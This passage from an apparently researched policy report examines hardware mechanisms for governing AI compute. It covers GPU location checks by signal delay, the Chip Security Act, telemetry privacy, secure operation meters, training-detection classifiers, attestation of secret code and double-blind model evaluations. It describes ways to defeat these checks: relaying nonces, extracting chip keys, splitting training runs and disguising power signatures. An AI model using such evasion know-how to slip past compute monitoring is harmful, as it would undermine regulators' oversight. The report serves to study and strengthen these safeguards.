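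The other way is for the hospital to collect the evidence. Nvidia's tool can verify evidence from a file, so the CVM could sign a report containing the auditor's nonce and give it to the operator to pass on. The report would have the same fields that the hospital already checks, none of which describes the hospital's data. This looks like the better option for long rentals, but it gives the tenant a duty that used to belong to the operator, and somebody has to decide what happens if a tenant refuses.

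Nvidia's announcement does not cover either arrangement. It would be bad for the hospital if a neocloud kept confidential computing (CC) mode off for everyone to protect its supply of chips.

### How delay puts a limit on distance

A signature can establish a chip's identity from any distance, but location requires a physical measurement. The leading proposal uses the travel time of a signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If one millisecond has passed, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away. In general:

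maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company exports GPUs to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in the city gets a signed reply from one of the chips after 4 milliseconds. That chip must be within 400 km. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, in the south, is about 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply that took 30 milliseconds would be much less informative, because the chip could be up to 3,000 km away or nearby on a congested network. Cables also rarely run in straight lines, and every router on the way adds delay.

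This works in the overseer's favour, because an operator can always slow a reply down to make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler wants it to look closer. However, radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious limit would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. In the Kuala Lumpur example, this raises the limit to 600 km, and China is still well outside it.

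The chip must sign its reply with a key that cannot leave the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could take the GPUs to Shenzhen and leave another computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the landmark. If only the GPUs can sign, that computer has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and wait for the answer. This adds at least 25 milliseconds, so the reply arrives too late to rule out China. The nonce prevents the smuggler from preparing signed replies before the GPUs leave. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers proof of identity and attacks on the timing, and includes a case study of Japan and China.

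The location tests are reliable only if the key cannot be extracted from the GPU. A smuggler who extracted it could load it into a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and pass every test while the GPU ran in Shenzhen.

Signing also takes time. The landmark can subtract the shortest time in which the chip could sign, but each millisecond above that minimum loosens the distance limit by 100 km. CC mode would make little difference, because the delay it adds to each command would loosen the limit by just over a kilometre. However, a GPU in CC mode would receive the nonce through the tenant's CVM, so the hospital would have to let its CVM answer the landmark.

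### Accuracy, cost and what location can't reveal

The lowest published figure for the accuracy of a location check is about 20 miles at best. Voltgrid News took it from a Tech Times article that credited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET published its study, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. Twenty miles is 32 km, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay, so that accuracy would require a landmark close to the data centre and a fast connection between them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require location checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles, or 0.8 milliseconds.

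Either figure is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not for BIS to tell two nearby data centres apart. A hospital in Strasbourg also couldn't get proof that its patient notes stayed in France, because Germany is just across the Rhine.

CSET's researchers compared signal timing with satellite positioning, network mapping, inventory software and several kinds of inspection. They judged only signal timing and physical inspection to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on leads from signal timing.

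CSET found several methods insecure, including inventory software. If Fleet Intelligence relies on the label the operator types in, it belongs in that group, however good its signature on the chip's identity is. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several resales. With Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, Nvidia checks its own customers on its own servers.

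The cost looks manageable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and roughly $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google Cloud servers, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary.

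CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its weaknesses. One is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company or part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would report the same location in both cases. Location is easy to report privately because it reveals nothing about the workload, but this also limits its use to BIS. Commerce has separate rules for customers who use chips remotely.

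The operator may want to hide the exact location too, since a precise address can reveal which building a client uses. With timing, the landmark can report only that a chip is within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur. *V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a more formal solution. A security chip on the server, called a Trusted Platform Module, signs a nonce, hashes of the software and a commitment to the location together, so nobody can attach one machine's location to another's software record. The server can add a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that it is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates.

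That proof is only as reliable as the coordinates it uses. Krishnan's draft takes them from a satellite receiver or a mobile network and assumes that the sensor has been checked separately. Transformer notes that satellite signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. The signature also comes from the server, so it would not reveal that someone had removed the GPUs and shipped them elsewhere. A combination in which the GPU signs the timed reply and the landmark publishes only the zone might work better.

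### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill.

The bill does not require a signature from the chip. A July 2025 version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, signal timing through a landmark server, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary may accept. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds that any one of these would be enough under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, with Commerce deciding which. Rehman objects that the audits need only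 be "periodic", which gives an operator time to move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. The deadline has moved from 180 days after enactment in the original bill to one year.

The bill's best chance now is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a chip-security section to the House version, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support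 for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the final package.

The industry's main objection is that the tracking requirements may not be feasible. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other industry groups called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026, the association described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

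Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass.

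Other evidence, however, also suggests that chip tracking is feasible. Reuters earlier interviewed independent experts who agreed with Foster that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the necessary technology. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes Nvidia's acknowledgment that a system sending limited data on location and configuration would be technically feasible. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its own customers to use a location tool. The claim that chip tracking is infeasible no longer looks convincing, but CSET's doubts about whether tracking can withstand a determined smuggler still stand.

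Nvidia's public concern has been trust in its chips. Chinese authorities have questioned their security, and the company insists that they contain no backdoors or kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. A failed location check under the present bill would give BIS a lead to investigate. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect. A licensing error could then stop the hospital's training job halfway through.

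### What the telemetry adds

Identity and location need very little information. Fleet Intelligence sends a good deal more, and the extra part is what could expose a tenant.

| Data | Needed for identity | Needed for location | What it could reveal about the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier and signature | Yes | Yes | Which chips the tenant used, to a reader who also has the booking records |
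| Firmware measurements | Yes, to trust the signature | Yes, to trust the signature | Nothing about the job |
| Delay of a signed reply | No | Yes | Nothing about the job |
| Utilisation, power and temperature | No | No | When the tenant works, how hard, and when the job ends |
| Memory bandwidth and network state | No | No | Clues to the kind of job and whether the GPUs share it |
| Errors and events | No | No | Crashes and restarts |

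The first premise holds for the first three rows. A regulator can learn that a particular GPU is genuine and within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur without anyone looking at a program or a patient note. Someone could still link repeated identifiers, which is the concern in the second premise.

The other three rows involve a different kind of data, and much more of it. The hospital's three-day job would involve about three daily integrity checks per GPU. In Nvidia's example configuration for outside monitoring tools, the tool reads the agent once a minute, which would produce 4,320 readings of every metric on each GPU over three days. If the job crashed at 2 a.m. and the hospital's engineer restarted it at 8 a.m., power draw would fall and later rise on all eight GPUs together. Anyone with the telemetry could see both events, guess that the GPUs were sharing one job, and tell that nobody was watching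 it overnight. They could probably also tell training from other work, since the classifiers that Ansari reviewed use this kind of data, but they would not learn what was in the notes.

The operator of an ordinary cloud can already see most of this, because it owns the servers and pays for the electricity. Under the new requirement, Nvidia would receive it too. The service's attestation works only with CC mode off, so the tenants it currently covers have no hardware protection against the operator. The telemetry would matter more if Nvidia extended the service to CC mode, where tenants have paid for that protection.

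Nvidia could avoid the problem by separating the two streams. Operators can already switch off individual monitoring components in the agent, or use an offline mode that writes its data to a file for them to inspect. A neocloud could in principle send BIS the signed identity and a location, and keep the power and utilisation readings on site. Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether this would meet the requirement.

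## Counting computation when the performance counters are switched off

An export official can use a location check to find out where a GPU is, but the hospital's regulator wants to know how much computing someone has done with it. In principle, the chip's performance counters could supply that number. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic on its NVLink and PCIe connections. Programmers use them to find out why their software is slow. CC mode turns all of them off, so when a tenant uses it for protection from the operator, the chip can't report how much computing the tenant has done.

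### Why CC mode turns the counters off

A count of operations can reveal secret data because programs often do different work on different data. Suppose an encryption program runs a short piece of code when a bit of the key is 1 and a longer piece when it is 0. Anyone who can read an instruction counter before and after each step can recover the key one bit at a time. Gloria Z points to attacks called CounterSEVeillance, which used performance counters to extract secrets in much this way.

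Researchers have found related leaks on GPUs. In *PAGE404* (2026), the attacker and the victim used separate partitions of one GPU. The GPU counts how often programs access memory pages so that it can move busy pages closer, and the partitions share the counting hardware. Through this hardware and the delays in moving pages, the attacker could tell workloads apart with about 90% accuracy and estimate the length of the text a language model had processed to within 4.6 tokens on average. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the links between GPUs to recognise 18 scientific and deep-learning applications. They found that the links leaked information even between virtual machines on Google's cloud, and they suggest restricting access to counters and making clocks less precise.

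These results help explain why the designers of CC mode left no counter readable, though they aren't evidence that the mode fails. The devtools setting brings the counters back and keeps encryption on, but a post by Nvidia describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled". A hospital that used this setting would lose much of the protection it was paying for.

The tenant and the regulator both have a good case. A spy needs many readings, close together, from a known chip, while a regulator needs only one total for a whole training run. But the GPU has no setting between readable counters and no counters. If the EU ordered operators to report operation counts tomorrow, an operator with tenants in CC mode would have to turn off their protection or send nothing. The two needs would conflict much less if the chip could add up its own counts and release only the total. The conflict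 therefore comes from the chip's design, and the chip maker would have to fix it.

### A meter that only the chip can read

Users can control and reset ordinary performance counters. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a "secure meter" that they could not. Combined with attestation, it could work like this:

1. Circuits in the GPU count operations as the chip performs them. Only firmware inside the trusted boundary can read the running count.
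2. The chip saves the count in memory that keeps its contents without power and accepts only higher values. Flash memory is too slow to record every operation and would wear out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy for one last save if the power failed.
3. At the end of the reporting period, the firmware puts the count and the regulator's nonce into a report, and the attestation key signs it.
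4. A collecting program, which itself runs in a TEE, checks the signatures and adds up the counts from all the chips.
5. The program signs and releases the total, or only a yes or no against a threshold.

The total computation counted on a set of chips may differ from the total used for a model, because a chip may work for several customers and a model may move between chips. Petrie and colleagues propose attaching their receipts to intermediate results, such as partly trained weights, and tracing these back to the model's random starting point without counting anything twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log of operations from a million separate sources would take about 30 megabytes, and suggests that machines along the way could summarise groups of counts. Without this kind of tracing, a developer could present one large training run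 as several small, unrelated ones.

Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second puts the meter in a separate processor beside the AI chip, as Petrie and colleagues propose. The third and cheapest adapts the existing counters, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and because firmware interfaces expose them. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies and a separate processor for treaties.

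A firmware update might be enough to add the cheapest version of this counting to GPUs that operators already own. The devtools setting suggests the chip can count while it encrypts. But Nvidia describes the counters in CC mode only as disabled, which could mean they stop counting or that nobody can read them. If they still count, new firmware could read them internally and add a total to the attestation report. Tenants could see from the measurements that this firmware was running, though they would need its source code to know what data it released. A count that survives power cuts and resists tampering by the chip's owner would probably need new hardware.

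No vendor appears to offer either version. Nvidia's list of attestation claims has no field for the number of operations. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a label for mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that stop after a fixed number of operations, and estimates that the necessary redesign or retrofit would take several years.

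The design also has open problems. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitor that can read more of a chip's internal state can also leak more of it. They also note that a trusted report from one GPU provides little evidence about a job running on thousands, and they leave open how to combine the reports.

### From 768 million bits to one

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume 40% utilisation:

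10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

That is about three and a half times the EU's threshold. If every GPU sent the regulator an hourly count as a 32-bit number, in units of a billion operations, the regulator would receive 24 million numbers, or 768 million bits. The real information content would be lower, because GPUs in the same run speed up and slow down together. The collecting program could release much less:

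| What leaves the cluster | Size | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly count from every GPU | 768 million bits | When the run started and paused, which chips failed, how efficiently each one worked |
| Hourly total for the cluster | About 110,000 bits | When the run started and paused, overall efficiency |
| One exact total | 57 bits | The size of the run to the nearest billion operations |
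| One total, rounded to the nearest 10^25 | 4 bits | About 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Whether the total passed 10^25 | 1 bit | It did |

Even the single exact total can reveal a trade secret. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. If the developer had announced that the model had 400 billion parameters, a reader could work out that it trained on about 14 trillion tokens, a figure developers often keep secret.

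Rounding hides such details but can obscure which side of the threshold a run is on. A run of 9.6 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 but rounds up to it. The collecting program should therefore compare the exact sum with the threshold and round only the figure it publishes.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but repeated answers reveal more. Suppose the regulator asks every day whether the running total has passed 10^25, and the answer is no for 28 days and yes on the 29th. If the regulator also knows the number and speed of the chips, it can calculate that their average utilisation was between 39.9% and 41.3%. With weekly questions, the range widens to between 33% and 41%, but the regulator learns of the crossing six days later than with daily questions. A single question on the last day would show only that utilisation was above 12%, and the answer would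 arrive 71 days after the total passed 10^25.

Letting the questioner change the threshold is worse, because each question can then halve the range of possible totals. If the range is initially zero to 10^26, ten questions would determine this run's total to within 0.3%. The obvious defence is to build the legal threshold and the reporting dates into the collecting program, so that it rejects questions about any others.

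Random noise can hide one tenant's job when many tenants share a total. Suppose a program adds an error with a standard deviation of 10^23 operations, or 1% of the threshold, to the total for a whole building. The hospital's job is at most 2 × 10^21 operations, too small to detect against an error some 50 times as large, while a total of 3.5 × 10^25 is still clearly over the threshold. But a building with a true total of 9.9 × 10^24 would appear to exceed the threshold about one time in six. The program also has to give the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats the question. If it drew a new error each time, averaging 10,000 answers would reduce the error to 10^21, small enough to reveal the hospital's job.

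### What the operator's bill already shows

For most tenants, the regulator doesn't need a counter. Performing 10^25 operations on GPUs of this speed takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, and the hospital rented eight GPUs for 72 hours, or 576 chip-hours. Any customer that rented fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours stayed below 10^25 operations, whatever it did with the chips, unless it was also renting elsewhere.

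Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari gives these records the top rating, "currently deployable". Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. This works in CC mode because the figures come from the operator's bookings, not the GPU.

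Chip-hours give an upper limit on computation, which can be well above the true figure. The 10,000 GPUs in the example use 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, enough for 8.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, which is two and a half times the number they actually perform. The difference matters less here because the cluster would cross the threshold at any utilisation above 12%. An exact count would be most useful for customers who use between 2.8 million and about 7 million chip-hours, where the upper figure is the amount a run at 40% utilisation needs to reach the threshold.

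Splitting a run between providers is a more serious weakness. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have appeared to be 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud bill to inspect.

Computation can also be estimated from electricity use, but only loosely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for power readings on two old GPU generations, and gives none for the A100's on-chip total-energy counter. The type of arithmetic matters even more. An A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so the same amount of electricity could correspond to very different totals. Even with a perfect counter, any rule based on operations would have to specify which kind to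 count.

None of these records shows whether the work was training. The developer could have used its 24 million chip-hours for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions), which doesn't count towards a limit on training.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classifiers, which learn to recognise a type of work from signals such as power draw, are meant to fill that gap. Ansari's main evidence is a set of classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, recorded on a university computing cluster whose users had no reason to hide anything. Ansari rates classification against evasive operators as "near-term", meaning that it still needs engineering but no fundamental research. In April 2026, Ansari could find no systematic test of classifiers against people trying to fool them.

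Three teams have since run such tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings from Nvidia's management software, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter on the supply to a whole data centre.

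| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | One a second from each GPU | Ten million a second from one GPU | At least two a second for the building |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | Simulated power traces |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
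| Result against the hardest disguise | 43 to 87% detected | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 27% detected in five minutes and 87% over a day |

Training is hard to hide because it takes extra work. For each token, a model in training first makes a prediction and then computes how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can move the resulting energy use around but can't eliminate it without giving up training. Their 43 to 87% figures come from a deliberately difficult scenario, in which the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings and used a disguise the classifier had not seen before. Disguised training across several GPUs was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, partly because the chips have to exchange so much data. That advantage may shrink as developers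 learn to train with less communication. Ansari mentions one distributed run that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Disguises also make training take longer. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' small-scale training experiments, the most effective disguise didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each step and needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. If this held at a large scale, the 100-day run would take 193 to 367 days, and the operator's records would show 22 to 64 million more chip-hours. Those extra hours would make a developer that hid from the power meter easier to detect from its bill.

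False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows without training. At that rate, a GPU that ran only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a regulator would have to look for persistent patterns rather than react to single flags. Kimpson and colleagues' meter detects the regular rhythm of training, in which thousands of GPUs compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. Their method still needs testing on a real data centre.

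### Which signals remain in CC mode

CC mode affects these signals differently, and the ones that survive are mostly those that come from outside the chip.

| Signal | With CC mode on | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Unchanged | Currently deployable |
| Power draw of the building | Unchanged | Currently deployable as a rough guide; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Network traffic and chip utilisation, for classifiers | The operator can still see how much traffic passes between servers, but loses most readings from the GPU | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
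| Operation counts on the chip | Off | Requires R&D |

Rahman and Tajdari take their readings from software that the operator or tenant controls, so either could falsify the readings. They list three requirements for trustworthy telemetry: a tamper-proof path from the sensor, a signature from a key rooted in the hardware, and attestation of the monitoring software. The GPU's existing root of trust could supply the signature. But in CC mode the operator gets only anonymous data about the card's health, so the readings would have to leave through the tenant's CVM.

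A current probe should still work on a GPU in CC mode, because the mode encrypts data but doesn't stop the GPU from drawing power. There seems to be no published test of this. But a probe may record too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of models, and others that reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. A regulator that kept ten million readings a second from the hospital's GPUs might therefore hold clues to the contents of the discharge letters. The probe would need to reduce its recording to a label such as "training" before any data left the device, just as a secure meter would reduce its counts to a total.

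A slower probe would also help. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected accuracy. A building meter collects even less data, and in a building with 10,000 GPUs, the hospital's eight would account for less than 0.1% of the GPUs' power. The building meter looks like the best of the three methods for privacy, and the regulator can install it without Nvidia's help.

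It is unclear how much an observer can learn about a language model running in CC mode. *OTRO* (2026) found that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, leaks information about its input through its memory access pattern, even when both the CPU and the GPU are protected. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied the side channels specific to language models inside TEEs.

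Until chips have secure meters, a developer that wants to keep CC mode on could count computation in software. Gloria Z suggests that the program inside the CVM could record the resources used for each job and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can secretly alter. This needs no new hardware, and the developer of the 10,000-GPU run could use it to show how much of its 24 million chip-hours was used for training. The regulator would have to trust the counting program, so it would need proof of exactly which program ran.

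## Proving what ran without showing it

When the hospital counts its own operations in software, a hash in the CPU's report proves which program did the counting. Without the program, the regulator can't tell whether the hash belongs to an accurate counter, a broken one or an unrelated program. If the hospital hands the program over, the regulator can match it to the hash, but it will also have read the hospital's code and can recognise the same program in every later report.

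Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that when code is secret, attestation proves only that something with a certain hash is running. For everything else, the regulator has to trust whoever supplied the expected hash. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble made essentially the same point in 2004: a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does.

A hash can reveal what was hashed even if the hospital never hands over the original. Anyone can download an open-weight model and hash it, so the hash of the hospital's base model could reveal which one it chose. Hashes also protect short or predictable data poorly. Someone who knew the template for a discharge letter could fill in every possible patient number, hash each version and look for a match.

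### Certifying a property in advance

Sadeghi and Stüble argued that the person checking a machine usually cares about a property of its software, such as "counts operations correctly", and not about the exact program. Their answer was property-based attestation. In the hospital's case it would work like this:

1. A laboratory that both sides trust reads the hospital's program and confirms that it has the property.
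2. The laboratory signs a certificate linking the program's measurement to the property.
3. When the program runs, the machine measures it as usual and proves that a valid certificate covers the measurement. The regulator sees only the property.

The last step needs special cryptography because an ordinary report reveals the measurement. Liqun Chen and colleagues published a protocol for it in 2006 and another in 2008 that removes the laboratory from the exchange. In the 2008 protocol, the parties agree on a list of acceptable programs, and the machine proves that its own program is on the list. If the list has 50 entries, the regulator learns only that the hospital is running one of the 50.

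Someone still has to read the code. In the 2006 version it is the laboratory, and in the 2008 version it is whoever decides what goes on the list. Imamura adds that a certificate proves only that the laboratory signed it, which the laboratory could do without inspecting anything. Reports from today's Nvidia GPUs also show their measurements openly, so for now a verifier trusted by both sides would have to check the full report and pass on only the property.

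The firmware can help prove properties of the chip. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) describes accelerators whose firmware records a fixed value in a register when it has, for example, disabled the debug port. The user compares the value with a list from the vendor. Firmware can't check a tenant's training program in the same way.

Imamura would replace the laboratory with software. The hospital gives its source code to two programs, each inside a TEE. One compiles the code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The other tests the code and signs a statement linking the same source hash to the test results. The regulator checks that both statements contain the same source hash, and that the hospital's CVM reports the measurement in the first statement. It can then conclude that the running program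 passed the tests, although nobody outside the hospital has read the source code. Only the compiling and testing programs have to be open to inspection.

Imamura's prototype runs an open-source security scanner on Python scripts inside an Intel TEE and signs the results. This falls far short of judging whether a training program counts correctly. A developer could also run many tests and present only the ones it passed, so Imamura recommends that the regulator specify the tests. How much a pass proves depends on the kind of test. A formal proof can establish that the code always behaves in a certain way, while testing the program with random inputs can show only that nothing went wrong in the time allowed.

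The scheme also doesn't solve the recognition problem. The regulator never sees the code but receives its hash, and because the certificates are reusable, it would receive the same hash every time the hospital ran the program. Chen's protocols hide which program is running, but somebody has to read the program's code first. Nobody has yet shown a way to both keep the code private and hide which program is running for anything as large as an AI training job.

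### An agreed checker beside the workload

A regulator may not need to know anything about the tenant's program. The regulator and tenant could agree on a second program, the checker, which runs beside the tenant's program inside the TEE and releases only a verdict. If every tenant uses the same checker, its hash doesn't identify any of them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of this kind for testing AI models. The developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The test runs as follows:

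1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and signs a report containing the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. Only then do they encrypt their files with keys that this TEE alone can recover, and upload them.
3. The TEE decrypts the files and runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the system.
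4. The TEE signs one overall score, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. It publishes the result in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly edit.

Someone who later uses the model can get a signed statement with each answer, confirming that it came from the model with that score.

The prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because it ran on Amazon enclaves without a GPU. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

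| | CPU, with enclave | CPU, without enclave | GPU, without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The GPU ran the uncompressed model, which explains much of the difference in accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on Blackwell suggest that the overhead could now be a few per cent for well-tuned text generation, so speed no longer looks like a serious objection to such checkers.

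### From stand-ins to a real model

Getting the parties to agree takes longer than running the computation. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They used an H100 with confidential computing on Microsoft's cloud. Neither side risked a real secret, because the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests.

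In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a test in which each side published a mock version of its files, so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the real ones. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. A regulator could hardly hold such a call for every job in a data centre, so it would need a standard checker that tenants approve once and reuse.

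Two years later, in August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, tested the model on questions that no model had ever processed, covering dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

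This test involved secret code as well as secret data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its program, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains basic mathematical operations that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. An auditor could then be fairly sure that the hidden code wasn't copying the auditor's questions out of the TEE, without learning how the model works.

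Google's engineers could not strip all the proprietary functions out of Gemini's code in the time they had. Some code was therefore neither inspected nor included on the list, and AVERI accepted this. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the exact build of the operating system either, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud operator and part of the verification chain. AVERI accepted this arrangement because both sides wanted the test to work. Under the same arrangement, a regulator that suspected the developer of cheating would be relying on that developer's own service to sign and verify the report.

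The US standards institute NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Certificates that tie a model to its data

A checker's result covers one job, but a regulator may also want to know which base model a model came from, which data went into it, and whether it produced a particular output. Signed workload certificates could provide this information. The startup Mithril Security built an early tool of this kind, AICert, which signs a link between a model's weights and the code and data that produced them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has also worked with Mithril on a demonstration of how secure hardware could enforce governance policies.

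Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built the most detailed version in *PAL*M* (2026), using an Intel CPU and an H100. For fine-tuning, the certificate contains hashes of the base model, tokenizer, settings, training data and finished model, together with the GPU's own attestation. Other certificates cover data preparation, training from scratch, testing and individual answers. The hash of what one stage produces appears again in the next stage's certificate, which links the two. The hospital could show that a particular letter came from its model, that the model came from a particular public base model, and that the training data had a particular hash, without showing the data.

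Hashing the data is harder than it sounds. Large datasets don't fit in the TEE's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. If the TEE hashed the whole disk beforehand, the operator could change a record afterwards. If it hashed the records one after another as they arrived, each new order would give a different result. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the order:

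H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

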